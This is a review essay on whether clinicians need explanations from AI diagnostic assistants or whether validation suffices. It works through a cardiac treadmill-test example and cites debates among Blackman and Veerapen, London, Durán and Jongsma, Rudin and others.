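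The arguments work better for some patients than for others, as two versions of the 58-year-old illustrate. In both, he takes no digoxin, the assistant returns 80%, and trials have shown that about 80% of patients with this score have the disease. The first man resembles most people in the training data, and his arteries have narrowed. The second has clear arteries and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart that can lower the ST segment during exercise even when the arteries are clear. Nobody in the training data had the syndrome, and the assistant has no input for it.

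### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex London as the figurehead of the case against requiring explanations. In 2019, London argued that the causes of disease are too poorly understood to justify demanding explanations. Physicians prescribe lithium for mood disorders and paracetamol for pain because these drugs work, although nobody fully understands how. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London argued that choosing a less accurate assistant because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

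One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that a physician who doesn't know how lithium works still knows why she prescribed it to a particular patient, because she knows which facts about the patient she weighed. She can't tell from an unexplained 80% which facts the assistant used. Another critic doubts that trial results for software carry over to new hospitals as well as those for drugs do. One model outperformed eye specialists during its development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

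Blackman and Veerapen reply that a physician can compare her patient with the people in the training data without having the output explained. That comparison is enough for the first man. It also works for the second if she knows about his syndrome and the documentation shows that nobody in the data had it. She could not tell from the trial's headline accuracy that the system might be wrong about him, because the syndrome is so rare that errors on every patient who has it would barely lower the figure.

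Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, agree that every assistant needs thorough testing but see no reason to choose between testing and explaining. They also think a radiography machine is a better comparison than a drug. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the user of a complex tool has to know how it can fail.

### Can current methods explain one prediction?

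A second argument for validation is that the available explanations aren't good enough. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can support decisions about individual patients. One reason is that a heat map doesn't show what in the bright area influenced the model's output, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. The clinician fills this gap herself, probably by assuming it was whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead validate each system in as many different populations as possible.

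Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, but a glucose level or a body mass index does, so a physician can judge whether it makes sense as a reason. The treadmill assistant uses inputs of this kind. Holm adds that an explanation can be genuine even if it simplifies, as the ideal gas law does, though he accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of a validated scientific model.

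Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not protect the second man. Both men have the same findings, so both get the same list, with ST depression at the top. The first man's physician would have reached the right diagnosis from the 80% figure alone. If nobody has diagnosed the second man's syndrome, the list misleads his physician just as it would if digoxin had caused the ST depression. Fixing the technical faults of current methods therefore won't remove Ghassemi and colleagues' worry about false reassurance.

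### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a physician is justified in believing an output she can't explain if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: tests against known solutions and real data, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. The evidence has to be local, since a system can be less reliable at one hospital than at another. They cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer software, which performed differently in New York and Copenhagen.

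Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only shift the problem of trust. If a second algorithm produces a heat map to explain the first, the physician needs a reason to trust the second algorithm, and explaining that one would take a third. This regress is less serious than it looks because, by their own standard, the physician could trust an explanation method that had passed enough tests, even if no one understood how it worked. Heat maps, however, have done poorly in tests. A what-if query needs no second algorithm because it only reruns the first.

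Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about whether reliability is enough. They present their theory as not requiring transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Reliability gives the physician an equally good reason to believe the 80% for both men, but she is wrong about the second. The process is right most of the time, but she can't tell from its record which patients it gets wrong.

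Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. Two physicians may both trust an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. This brings them closer to their opponents, because a physician can't assess the input data unless the assistant shows them.

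### When the physician knows something the assistant doesn't

Blackman and Veerapen present a dilemma about treatment recommendations that applies equally to diagnoses. If a clinician has other relevant knowledge, she can combine it with an unexplained output. If she has none, she couldn't assess an explanation anyway. Either way, she doesn't need an explanation.

The first half of the dilemma reaches its conclusion too quickly. Suppose the second man's physician finds an old letter that mentions his syndrome. She now knows that his ST depression is weak evidence about his arteries, but not how much it contributed to the 80%. If the assistant lets her withhold the ST result, it returns 40%, which still reflects his age and type of pain. Validation can't give her that figure, because it describes groups of patients and she needs a calculation for this one. Without the query, she could still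 protect him by ignoring the 80% and ordering a scan. The explanation preserves the useful part of the assistant's advice and might spare him a scan, but she needs her own knowledge to catch the error.

If there is no letter, the second half of the dilemma holds. She has no reason to withhold the ST result, and she won't get one from any list of findings.

Being able to discount findings can also lead her to harm the first man. If he is slim and active, she may decide that he is an exception too, withhold his ST result and reject a correct diagnosis. Explanations improve her decisions about unusual patients only if she can tell which patients are unusual.

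### Justifying the decision and answering for it

Holm's main argument for explanations concerns the conversation between physician and patient. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her physician can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this treatment should work better for her than the alternatives. Holm concludes that decisions a physician and patient make together require an explanation, while accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

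According to Blackman and Veerapen, medicine already often manages without explanations. Up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and physicians reach some diagnoses only by excluding everything else. But a physician who diagnoses by exclusion can say what she excluded and how, so she can justify the diagnosis even though she doesn't know what causes the illness.

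Holm's argument is weaker when the physician can confirm the diagnosis. She can tell the first man that his pain and his tracing suggest narrowed arteries and that a scan will confirm this or rule it out. Those are her own reasons, and they hold whether or not the assistant used them. The woman's physician has no comparable test to show which operation will turn out best.

A physician may also have to defend her decision after a patient is harmed. One author in the review argues that if she had followed an unexplained output, she could not show in court that doing so was reasonable. Others fear that physicians will follow the software to avoid having to justify disagreeing with it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a good decision can have a bad outcome, so the physician should be judged on whether she weighed all the evidence properly. They compare an opaque assistant to clinical guidelines,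 which physicians use even though about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. However, a guideline lists the findings that trigger its advice, so the second man's physician could see that it depended on ST depression. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a recent review, describes legal responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnosis as incompletely resolved.

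*AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that human judgement is opaque too, since people often rationalise their decisions afterwards. But a physician can ask a colleague whether the patient's syndrome would change his opinion, and he can reconsider even if his account of how he reached that opinion was inaccurate.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments from justice and fundamental rights rule out black boxes that decide on their own, but not those that advise a clinician. Their conclusion depends on the clinician being able to catch the system's mistakes. Yet they support their claim that explanations don't help clinicians correct errors with evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. That evidence counts just as much against relying on a clinician to supervise an unexplained system. She would be accountable for the second man's diagnosis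 but would give him little protection against a mistake.

### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) agrees that explaining a black box afterwards is a bad idea but argues, against both sides, that developers should build models people can understand from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions and says most developers never try to build an interpretable alternative.

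Suppose an interpretable assistant multiplies the odds of coronary disease by a fixed number for each finding, and the number for ST depression is 6. The second man's physician can cross out the ST depression and divide his odds of 4 to 1 by 6, which gives odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%. She doesn't need an explanation method, because the screen shows the calculation. If she doesn't know about the syndrome, this model misleads her as badly as any other.

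The main objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen put it mathematically. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't beat the best model overall:

$$\max_{f \,\in\, \text{interpretable}} \text{accuracy}(f) \;\le\; \max_{f \,\in\, \text{all}} \text{accuracy}(f)$$

This is true, but the two sides could still be equal, and the comparison is between ideal models that no developer has. Developers choose a model using limited data, and a wider choice gives them more ways to pick one that relies on a quirk of those data. Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers can guard against this by testing on data they held back. But if the held-back patients came from the same hospital, the test wouldn't expose a model that relies on the referring clinic, because the clinic would predict disease in those patients too.

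Developers need to measure how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model loses on each task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models could defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to find patterns in more data than people can handle. Their concern seems stronger for models that read X-rays than for models that use a dozen findings from a treadmill test. Grote, a philosopher, compares explaining black-box models, relying on their track record and building interpretable models, and finds the last most promising for medicine.

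If an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, whether it is still the better choice depends on how many exceptions physicians can recognise. Suppose the black box diagnoses 850 of 1,000 patients correctly and the interpretable model 830. Physicians would have to correct at least 20 more errors with the interpretable model than with the black box to make up the difference. Two patients with a rare syndrome would be too few, but thirty with ST depression from digoxin could be enough if their physicians noticed the drug in most cases and would have missed it with the black box.

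### Explanations for developers and auditors

Explanations have exposed serious faults that validation could miss. In a well-known case that Blackman and Veerapen recount, a model learned that asthma lowered the risk from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. A test on past records would have confirmed the model's predictions, since those patients had done better. The danger would have appeared only once a hospital used the model to decide who could manage with less care. London replies that the model was accurate about patients who receive the usual treatment, and that the mistake lay in using it for a different decision. But developers are more likely to notice that mistake if they can see that the model links asthma to lower risk.

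CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as containing a tumour. An explanation method revealed that the model had used the patient's eyeball. This is a common flaw, and developers now often remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. A test that counted only correct answers would have scored this scan as a success.

Ghassemi thinks explanations can and should help people audit AI systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk she gave. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could discard clinically implausible models before spending money on a trial.

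An auditor can also get useful results from an explanation method that is too unreliable for a physician. Suppose a method wrongly highlights the eyeball in 20% of scans when the model is sound, and highlights it in 50% when the model does use the eyeball. Over 500 scans, an auditor would expect to see the eyeball highlighted about 100 times if the model is sound and 250 times if it is faulty, a difference too large to miss. She can then remove the eyes from the scans and check whether accuracy falls. A radiologist with one patient and one highlighted eyeball can't tell whether the model or the explanation is faulty, and the diagnosis may be correct either way.

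The journal editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* describes a similar division proposed by Pierce and colleagues. They argue that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about the current patient, and that the best reason to demand explanations is to improve care for future patients. Cinà and colleagues see the two aims as more connected, because a clinician who notices an odd reason can report it and so reveal a fault that affects many patients.

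Some bedside queries do help the current patient, though, and may be of little use to an auditor. When the second man's physician runs the model without his ST result and gets 40%, the answer is useful because of the letter in his file. An auditor who ran the same query on thousands of records would learn how much the model relies on ST depression, but not which patients' physicians had a reason to ignore it.
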